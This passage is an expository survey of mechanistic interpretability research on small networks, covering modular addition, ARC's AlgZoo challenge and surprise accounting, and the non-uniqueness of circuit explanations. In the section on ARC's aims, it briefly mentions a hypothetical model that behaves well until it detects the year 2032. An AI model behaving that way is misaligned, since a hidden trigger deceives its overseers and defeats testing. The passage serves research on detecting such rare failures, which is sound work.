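The two directions are opposite, so all four midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the points closest to it form two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza. The network doubles the direction to get the answer. Doubled, 51.4 and 231.4 degrees both point to 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2. The network can do this with absolute values instead of multiplying a's values by b's, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU nodes can compute an absolute value.

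The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. If a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, as 6 and 3 are, their midpoint lies near the centre and all the scores shrink. The score for one frequency is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

so it depends on the difference between a and b as well as on their sum. Zhong and colleagues tested for this by keeping a single circle in each network. The second network's accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, with no right answers at all for certain differences between a and b, while the first network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. For the second network's single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75 percent. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4 percent, because pairs that were opposite on one circle were closer together on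 another.

Zhong and colleagues then blended fixed and normal attention in different proportions. Networks with more normal attention tended to learn the clock algorithm and those with less tended to learn the pizza algorithm, with a sharp change between the two. Wider networks needed more normal attention to learn the clock algorithm. Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms, but many more used neither in a recognisable form. By the researchers' strict measure, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on clean circles, as did between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained.

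### What the ReLU nodes contribute

Neither account explained how the ReLU layer produces its waves. Nanda and colleagues had shown which waves go in and which come out, and Zhong and colleagues had checked the doubling by trying all inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, looked for the missing step in networks with fixed attention. They found that each node mainly handles one frequency and has its own shift φ. If the midpoint lies at distance r in direction u, the node computes roughly

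h = ReLU(r · cos(u + φ))

and passes this on to candidate c with the weight cos(C + 2φ). The shift in the outgoing weight is almost exactly twice the shift in the incoming weights.

We can check this with five nodes whose shifts are 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. For p = 7 and the numbers 5 and 4, the midpoint has r = 0.90 and u = 231.4 degrees, and the activations are 0, 0.50, 0.87, 0.04 and 0. The right answer, 2, gets −0.20 + 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.51 from the three active nodes. The next highest, 3, gets 0.32. Together, the five nodes give the right answer for all 49 pairs, although no single node contains that answer. Each node contributes a distorted wave, and because the shifts are evenly spaced, the distortions nearly cancel in the sum.

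In the trained network, hundreds of nodes do this for four frequencies. Yip and colleagues compare the sum to estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one per node. The estimates were off by 3 to 5 percent. They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. Of the 151 networks, 100 matched closely enough for them to calculate errors, and in those 100 the error was below 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies.

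They also explained why the scores of their main pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula. The clock formula accounted for 98 percent of the variation, and the pizza formula for 86 percent. Most nodes carry a second, weaker wave at twice the main frequency. This wave helps most when a and b are nearly opposite, where the pizza method is weak, and it makes the final scores look like the clock's.

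Later work questions the sharp division into two algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues published and found the activations of the clock and pizza networks nearly identical in shape. In both, two directions captured more than 99 percent of the variation. A network that received a and b side by side, instead of added together, looked quite different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one more general procedure. This procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from several of its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. Each frequency likewise narrows down the answer, and together they leave one candidate.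 Both descriptions could be correct, since two programs can differ line by line and still follow the same plan.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a network without attention, with p = 23 and 512 ReLU nodes. Even its raw weights are readable, because each node's weights for the inputs 0 to 22 follow a single cosine curve almost perfectly. The nodes cover all 11 possible frequencies, and the shifts within each frequency are evenly spread, as in the example with five nodes. The researchers also explain how each node gets its frequency. The node starts with random amounts of every frequency, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned grows fastest and comes to dominate. They call the result a full mechanistic interpretation, though much of their theory replaces ReLU with squaring, which is easier to analyse. For ReLU, *Probability-Signature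 Dynamics* (2026) contains a proof that even with random shifts, the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of nodes grows.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how well researchers understand a network by how short a proof of the network's accuracy can be. Researchers can prove its accuracy without understanding it by running it on every input, but that proof is extremely long. If they know why the network works, they can shorten the proof by treating many inputs at once.

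Gross and colleagues studied 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have one attention head and no ReLU layer, and they were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is one smaller, so the largest dominates. It then copies what it has attended to into the output.

A proof in this sense consists of a calculation on the weights and an argument that its result can never exceed the true accuracy. Wherever the researchers have no explanation for a part of the network, the calculation must assume the worst about it. The argument is short, so they measured the length of a proof by the number of operations in the calculation. The main results, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

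| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the separate parts of the network and ignore the order of the numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole interpretation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If no smaller number can cause a wrong output on its own, a mixture of them can't either, so the proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Much smaller numbers get almost no attention, so the third proof can group these cases further.

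The shortest proofs established less, since the interpretation leaves out small terms that the calculation then has to assume are as harmful as possible. Among proofs of similar length, the result was better for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. A single figure for the length therefore doesn't measure understanding, and we have to look at the proven accuracy as well. At one extreme, a proof that accuracy is at least zero takes no work and requires no understanding at all. (Another proposal, surprise accounting, comes up in the next section.)

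Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the ReLU layer in modular addition. Using the picture of rectangles, they could prove an upper limit on its error across all inputs without running any of them, in a number of steps at most proportional to the number of parameters. The limits were 48 to 70 percent, while the true errors were 3 to 5 percent. Any limit below 100 percent shows that the picture is of some use, but these are far above the true errors. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to not being able to calculate efficiently how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

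Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty with attention. When they simplified several grids of weights separately and assumed the worst about how the small errors combine, their estimate of the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof established nothing. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, researchers could describe a network's algorithm correctly and still have to run the network on a very large number of inputs to prove that it almost always works.

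## How small must a network be before it is fully understood?

A network with fewer parameters is not always easier to explain. The modular addition network had about 227,000, and five waves accounted for nearly everything it did. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also developed the mechanistic estimates for random networks, published *AlgZoo* as a challenge to other researchers. Its models are much smaller, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. They are transformers and recurrent networks that ARC trained on simple tasks with known answers. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put a lot of work into understanding one with 432 parameters but didn't succeed.

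### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 1, 5, 2, the right answer is the first position.

These networks are recurrent, which means that they read the list one number at a time and use the same hidden nodes for each number. At every step, a hidden node receives the new number x and the activations h that all the hidden nodes had after the previous step:

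new h = ReLU(Wh + vx)

The activations start at zero, and the network has no biases. After the last number, the output layer calculates one score for each position in the list, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

If we write the steps below one another, we get an ordinary feedforward network. A list of ten numbers makes ten hidden layers, which all have the same weights, and one new input enters at each layer. What we know about linear regions therefore applies here too. ARC analysed three of these networks, using random lists whose numbers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

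| Numbers in the list | Hidden nodes | Parameters | Multiplications per forward pass | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 12 | about 99.99% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 56 | 98.5% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 2,624 | 95.3% |

### Ten parameters

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that always finds it. The two hidden nodes, p and q, first read x₁:

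p = ReLU(x₁)

q = ReLU(−x₁)

Then they read x₂:

p′ = ReLU(−p + q + x₂)

q′ = ReLU(p − q − x₂)

The score for the first position is p′ − q′, and the score for the second is q′ − p′. Here are two forward passes:

| Inputs | p, q | Sums in the second step | p′, q′ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 3, 0 | 2, −2 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 |
| 5, 3 | 5, 0 | −2, 2 | 0, 2 | −2, 2 |

The first position correctly scores higher for (3, 5), and the second for (5, 3). This works for any two different numbers because p − q always equals x₁, even if x₁ is negative. The first score is therefore x₂ − x₁ and the second is x₁ − x₂, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

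The trained network works in a similar way, but its weights are less tidy. ARC first rescaled the nodes so that the weights on the inputs became 1 and −1, which doesn't change the output, as we saw with the XOR network. It then looked at the second score minus the first. In each linear region, this difference has the form

a₁x₁ − a₂x₂

where both coefficients are positive. If we draw x₁ and x₂ as the two axes of a plane, there are six regions, shaped like wedges that meet at the origin. In four of them, one coefficient is larger than the other, but these wedges lie far enough from the diagonal x₁ = x₂ that the right score still wins. Mistakes can happen only in the two wedges that contain the diagonal, where the coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048.

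Suppose a₁ is larger than a₂ by this amount. For the inputs 1 and 1.0003, the difference is positive, so the network wrongly picks the second number as the smaller. The line where its answer changes is tilted from the diagonal by about 0.014 degrees, on both sides of the origin. Random pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the share of wrong answers is about 0.028 degrees out of 360, or 1 in 13,000. ARC reports that the measured error rate is very close to this. The calculation took a handful of operations, while an equally precise estimate from random inputs would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

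### Counting surprise in bits

ARC uses a method called surprise accounting to tell whether such an analysis is complete. It measures, in bits, how surprising a network's behaviour still is once we have an explanation. A yes-or-no observation that could equally well have gone the other way counts as one bit, and a coincidence with a 1 in 2,048 chance counts as 11, because 2,048 is 2¹¹.

An explanation can always be made to fit by adding enough special cases, so its own lucky details also have to count:

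total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight yes-or-no inputs and always outputs "true". Without any explanation, the total surprise is 256 bits, because each of the 256 possible inputs could have given "true" or "false". The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing this adds one bit but leaves only about 106 bits of surprise, for a total of about 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact opposite of the top half. For example, the top half computes "A and B" where the bottom half computes "not A or not B". One of the halves must always be true, so no surprise remains. Checking the whole pattern takes 23 yes-or-no observations, each adding one bit,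 so the total is 23 bits.

The same accounting for the ten-parameter network looks like this:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four weights between hidden nodes is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2,048 in each of the two wedges around the diagonal | 22 |
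| What remains unexplained | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no higher than the number of bits that training put into selecting the network. Roughly, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random choices of weights did this well, training would have supplied 40 bits. ARC thinks 40 is plausible here because training probably had to make the coefficients around the diagonal almost equal, but it didn't measure the number. The claim that this network is fully understood therefore depends partly on judgement.

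### Why checking every piece stops working

The analysis above went through the linear regions one by one. ARC calls this "pretty 'brute force'" and would not accept it for a much deeper network, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The 432-parameter network uses its 16 hidden nodes ten times, so it has 160 on-or-off states and up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. Even if only a tiny fraction of these occur, there may be far too many to check.

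Surprise accounting also limits the length of such a list. Training can't put more bits into a network than its weights can hold. If each weight has 32 bits, 432 weights hold 13,824 bits, so an explanation that needs more than 13,824 separate yes-or-no checks can't count as full understanding, even if every check succeeds. Such a list would also take more computation than running the network on random inputs.

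The 32-parameter network is already deep enough that ARC wants something better than a complete list. Its researchers found approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one calculation stand for several similar ones. They made two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They are less sure than before that this is a full understanding, but they learned enough to build a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99 percent instead of 98.5 percent.

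### 432 parameters

One forward pass through the 432-parameter network takes 2,624 multiplications. Processing the ten input numbers takes 160, and computing the scores takes another 160. The remaining 2,304 come from the 256 weights between hidden nodes, which are each used nine times because they have nothing to multiply at the first of the ten steps. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person could finish in a little over seven hours, about a fifth of the time needed for the digit network.

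ARC looked for groups of nodes that receive almost nothing from the rest of the network, and found that nodes 2 and 4 form such a group. If we round their weights to whole numbers, they compute

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

For the list 3, 1, 5, 2, this gives:

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₂ + n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

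The last column is the largest number so far. Node 2 holds the previous maximum, and node 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. (If all the numbers so far are negative, the sum stays at 0.)

Node 7 computes how far the latest number falls below this running maximum. Node 6 does nearly the same but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum, and node 1 leaves out the third-latest. Leaving numbers out helps because the maximum changes only when the largest number is dropped, which reveals that number's position and the value of the second-largest. In the list above, dropping 3, 1 or 2 leaves the maximum at 5, but dropping 5 lowers it to 3. The network must still find the position of the second-largest number.

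ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. The hand-built network is right 99 percent of the time but needs 22 hidden nodes, while the trained network has 16. ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's nodes to those of the hand-built one. ARC had explained five of the trained network's nodes, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected, so they don't separate into small groups. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated nodes.

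Above all, several researchers at ARC could not deduce from the weights that the network is right 95.3 percent of the time, although they worked for much longer than the day a person needs to work out any single answer.

### Has anyone met the challenge?

ARC asks for a method that estimates this network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Running the network on a hundred random inputs takes 262,400 multiplications and typically gives an estimate about two percentage points from the true accuracy. Since the accuracy is already known to be 95.3%, a method could print that number or come close to it by luck. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and measuring the method's average error over many noisy copies of the network.

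Several readers worked on the puzzle in the comments on ARC's post. One found a formula that accounts for about 99 percent of the variation in the sums at nodes 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. This reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce the pattern, and had not looked at most of the other nodes.

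Keane studied the whole network and found that disabling almost any node greatly reduced its accuracy, so an explanation could leave out very little. But when Keane set all but the two largest numbers in the list to zero, the network was right every time, and its behaviour became easier to see. The activations move along a spiral as the network reads on, and the output weights convert the angle reached into a position. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

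Another commenter asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, which would require deducing from the weights what he had only observed. Keane then found that the pattern of active nodes stays fairly stable after a large number arrives. Once the pattern is known, all the later steps can be written as one linear formula. But each ordered pair of positions has its own formula, and ten positions make 90 such pairs. Keane wasn't sure he had "exactly followed the brief".

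His simplification also removes the network's errors, which an estimate most needs to account for. The network makes no mistakes with only two numbers left in the list, so its errors on ordinary lists must come from the other eight. To arrive at an estimate of 95.3 percent, one has to predict how often those eight numbers change the result.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets the challenge. In May, Wu and colleagues still listed trained networks as a key open problem. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares their result to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. ARC expects this to be much harder. ARC also helps run a public contest for estimating a network's average activations from its weights. The contest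 also begins with random networks, and AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* calls methods for trained ones "remarkably hard".

### Is this standard too strict?

Arguably, few people need to understand a network fully. A partial account is often enough for an engineer who wants to repair a particular error, or a scientist who wants to know which procedure a network has learned. Someone who only wants to know how often the 432-parameter network is right can run it a few thousand times, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

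Other puzzles require researchers only to find a network's algorithm. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* publishes small networks for this purpose, such as one that counts the different symbols in a list of ten. Even then, it can be unclear when a puzzle is solved. Stephen Casper challenged others to find the secret rule by which a small transformer labelled its inputs. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, he marked the challenge as solved with an asterisk, because the winners had not written down the rule but had argued convincingly that doing so was not feasible.

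Surprise accounting would at least give such disputes a common measure. ARC accepts a table of unrelated facts as a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised them, provided no other explanation has a lower total. The standard is also less strict than proof. Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst about every small error they couldn't explain. ARC instead assumes that parts of a network are unrelated until somebody points out a connection, much as mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros although nobody has proved it. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, such an estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, the estimate can be wrong if there is a connection nobody has noticed.

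ARC wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, even if this is far too rare for sampling to detect. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simplified example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them to get one in 10¹⁸, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Rare failures may also become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

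For this purpose, a person doesn't have to understand the explanation. ARC expects that explanations of large networks may be as long and as incomprehensible as the networks themselves, and that a program would read them instead of a person. Such an explanation would fail two of the four tests for an interpretation described earlier, because it would be neither short nor in terms people can reason with. ARC accepts this and says "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. It says it now concentrates on matching sampling, which it generally considers easier than full understanding, but it says even that would be "a major research breakthrough" for the 432-parameter network.

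The result for 432 parameters therefore doesn't rule out saying useful things about larger networks. ARC claims only that anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand the AlgZoo networks, because language models can easily do the same tasks. This seems right, but parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Anyone can find the modular addition network's exact accuracy by trying every question, but nobody can try every list in AlgZoo, because the lists can contain any numbers. The 432-parameter network may also be hard to explain partly because it is so small. ARC's tidy version used 22 nodes, but the trained network has only 16.

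ARC is also betting that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it. Its executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the history of mathematics gives some reason for optimism, but puts the chance that the bet is right at "less than 50-50".

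## Does the calculation settle which explanation is right?

Surprise accounting measures how much an explanation leaves unexplained, but a second, different explanation might do equally well. To see how two explanations can compete, we can look at another network for XOR:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

It has two hidden nodes, like the first XOR network, but it measures how far apart the inputs are instead of counting them. The two networks give these outputs:

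| x₁ | x₂ | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

For inputs between 0 and 1, the networks agree whenever at least one input is exactly 0 or 1. Someone who started from any of the four standard inputs and changed only one number within that range therefore couldn't tell which network produced the outputs.

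Anyone with the weights can immediately tell the two networks apart. It is less clear whether a single network's weights and activations fit only one explanation of how it works.

### Counting the explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. They define an explanation as an algorithm together with the places in the network where its steps happen. They note that interpretability papers usually refer to "the circuit" for a task, as if there were only one.

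One of their networks computes XOR with two hidden layers of three nodes each. It has 18 weights, so a person could do the multiplications for a forward pass in three minutes. The researchers searched it in two ways.

The first search started by finding which parts of the network could reproduce its output. A program removed nodes and connections in every possible combination and ran each remaining circuit as its own network. It then calculated the circuit error, the share of inputs for which the circuit and the full network give different answers. The error was zero for 85 circuits. Next, the program tried to read every node in these circuits as a logic gate, counting activations above some threshold as 1 and the rest as 0. The gates had to fit together and produce XOR. The program found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, more than 45,000 in total.

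The first XOR network shows how one circuit can have several readings. Let A mean "at least one input is 1", which we read from h₁, and let B mean "both inputs are 1", which we read from h₂. The output node might compute "A and not B", or it might compute "A differs from B". These two gates disagree only if B is true and A is false, and no input of 0s and 1s produces that combination, so every forward pass fits both readings.

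We can distinguish the two explanations with an interchange intervention, which puts an activation from one forward pass into another. We first run the network on (1, 1), which gives h₂ = 1. Then we run it on (0, 0), but set h₂ to 1 before calculating the output. Since h₁ is 0, y = 0 − 2 × 1 = −2. If we read outputs above ½ as "yes", this output means "no". This matches "A and not B", but not "A differs from B", which would give "yes".

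The second search used this kind of test. It began with an algorithm and looked for nodes that could stand for the algorithm's variables. For every pair of inputs, the program swapped a value in the network and the corresponding value in the algorithm, then compared the answers. The share of pairs with matching answers is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

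Counting these explanations overstates how much some of them differ. In another network of the same size, four of 56 logical formulas for XOR passed the test. Two of them, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", matched the same nodes with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, so most people would consider them the same explanation. However, the step "at least one" also fitted either of two nodes, which is a real difference in where the step happens.

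When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two nodes to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2 percent did in the second. The figures for the first search are too low because the program skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

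Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the change was no longer clear beyond four gates. A network with more tasks may have fewer unused parts that could support alternative explanations. This gives some hope that language models, which perform many tasks, have fewer competing explanations, but a test with six gates is far too small to tell.

The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two hidden layers of 128 nodes, followed by narrow layers of three. They couldn't list all its circuits, so they searched only the narrow last part, using the activations that reached it from real images, and found 3,209 circuits that made no errors. Any working circuit in the first part can be joined to any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits if the first part has at least one. The complete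 first part counts as one, although it simplifies nothing. The test therefore shows that a larger network can also have many working circuits, but not that any of them is small enough to be useful.

### What it means for a network to match an algorithm

The theory behind interchange interventions is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm. We need a translation from activations to the algorithm's variables, and for every permitted change the following must hold:

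translation of (result of the changed network) = result of the changed algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), and has to say whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm checks whether x₁ equals x₂, then whether x₃ equals x₄, then whether the two answers agree.

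Geiger and colleagues give a ReLU network that does this with hand-chosen weights. Its first hidden layer has four nodes. Two are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are also the hidden nodes of our second XOR network, and the other two do the same for x₃ and x₄. The first two nodes together represent "x₁ equals x₂", which is true when both nodes are 0.

Suppose the input is (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is "no". We then replace the activations of the first two nodes with those from the input (0, 1, 0, 1), whose first pair is unequal. In the algorithm, both pairs now count as unequal, so the answer becomes "yes". The network's answer also changes to "yes".

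In this example every variable has its own nodes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions alone doesn't determine where each variable is in the network. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable a separate block of nodes.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm so neatly. Geiger's team had earlier found no suitable groups of nodes in a network trained on this puzzle. The algorithm did match after the team rotated the activations, which means describing them as mixtures of nodes, like the sum and difference of the French and dog facts. Researchers therefore have to decide which translations to allow.

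Geiger and colleagues show why this matters with a small circuit. It first computes whether x₁ equals x₂, then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without separately storing whether x₃ equals x₄. We can still work that out from the two stored values, because x₃ equals x₄ exactly when the first result and the final answer agree. A translation that is allowed to combine the two values will therefore find the missing variable. Whether the circuit carries out the original algorithm depends on whether we accept this translation.

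### When the translation does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the test is uninformative if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that every layer has different activations for different inputs, and that suitable activations in each layer can produce every possible output. The network also needs enough nodes, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.

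We can think of the translation as an enormous table. No two inputs have the same activations, so the table can list the values that the algorithm's variables should have for each input. An interchange intervention changes one of these values. The translation then has to turn the new list back into activations, which can be any activations that make the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm requires. The network therefore passes the test even though the table, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

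The researchers found that training can produce such translations. They used sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm tracks the order of the names. With a small neural network as the translation, this algorithm matched language models perfectly even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task at all.

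The match failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training data, so the translation had apparently learned facts about particular names. Testing an explanation on new inputs can expose this kind of failure, but it isn't a complete safeguard, because other translations by Sutter and colleagues did work on new inputs.

A more direct solution is to permit only linear translations, in which every variable is a weighted sum of activations. A weighted sum can't act as a lookup table for arbitrary inputs, so the theorem no longer applies. For the sentences with names, linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model did.

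But this restriction assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't, and call the choice between linear and more flexible translations a dilemma, because a linear one may miss something that is there and a more flexible one may find something that isn't. The risk of missing something may be small in practice, since Geiger and colleagues knew of no large language model that had been shown to store a variable of this kind nonlinearly.

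### A linear translation can also mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a second way for a wrong explanation to pass the test, even with linear translations. Its thought experiment adds a node to a language model. The node's value is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The node has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect the output. A separate direction in the activations determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

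We can put numbers on this. Suppose the model continues with "are" if the value along the second direction is above 0, and with "is" otherwise:

| Subject | Gender node | Verb direction | Sum | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | is |
| The man, with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

This translation treats the sum of the two values as a single variable. To raise the sum for the man's sentence to the sum for the woman's, the intervention adds 2, split equally between the two directions. That pushes the value along the verb direction above 0. A researcher who saw only the result would think the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", although the gender node isn't connected to anything.

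The researchers use the term "parasite feature" for one that joins a direction that sorts the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that a linear translation can join the two whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough, and they found a probable case in the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 when it added two-digit numbers.

A person adding 27 + 64 on paper carries a one, because 7 + 4 = 11. Adding 18 + 11 needs no carry. If the model stores "carry a one" as a variable, replacing its value in the first sum with the value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear translation produced such changes in the model, so it passed the usual test for locating the variable.

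When the researchers then removed the two directions that this translation used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random directions left it at about 99.1 percent. If the model had used the translation's directions to carry ones, its accuracy should have fallen far more. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so Sutter and colleagues call this strong evidence rather than proof.

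Parasite features are a different problem from having too many explanations. Each of the 85 circuits reproduced its network's answers, and the difficulty was choosing among them. A parasite feature would mislead even if it were the only explanation found.

### Which remedy helps with which problem

We may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control a network. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists don't have to choose one permanently. Similarly, an engineer with 85 circuits could use whichever is most convenient.

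This is a reasonable answer to the problem of too many explanations if they agree about everything the engineer will do with the network, but they may not. "Count the inputs and subtract two if both are 1" and "take the difference" explain XOR equally well when the inputs are 0 or 1, but they disagree when both inputs are 0.5. The answer is less convincing for parasite features. Researchers could control the model's sums with the carry direction, but someone who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that removing it would ruin addition.

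Stricter causal tests are more useful for that problem. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for the whole network, and that researchers should have to show that any part they leave out has no effect. This would rule out circuits that reproduce the right answers but ignore parts that the network uses. The removal test in Llama instead checks whether the network needs a part that the explanation includes.

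Neither test prevents an unlimited translation from performing the algorithm's computation itself. Preventing this requires limiting the translation and testing on new inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit seems too simple a rule, since one extra node is hardly a reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, this rule also left more than one explanation.

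Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an explanation, without trying to say what it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. They deal with the problem of too many explanations by comparing whole families of networks instead of single circuits.

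The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It measures how well weighted sums of one network's activations reproduce another's. If two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to the other about as often as it is closer to its own variant. The score is 1 if a network's own variant is closer in half of the comparisons, and 0 if it is always closer.

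Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose procedures they already knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. They built each procedure into a transformer by hand and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, but pairs with one sorting and one counting procedure averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely the procedures were related.

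Sun and Toneva then compared versions of GPT-2 with models from the Pythia family, using the task with two names. Other researchers had found that the two families solve it with different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, someone could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

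To make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts of a model matter for the task. They took this from circuits that others had found, so their method still depends on a search for circuits. It also can't show what the shared procedure is, and they acknowledge that their comparison, too, would become uninformative if unlimited translations were allowed.

Hu and colleagues make a broader proposal, a logic of inference consisting of questions that researchers should answer before they claim to have found a mechanism. Researchers should treat their choice of nodes, features or circuits as a hypothesis, and check how much a result depends on the way they measured it. They should also ask what each part does, and whether the network uses a piece of information or merely contains it. For example, the subject's gender can be read from the gender node, but the model never uses the node.

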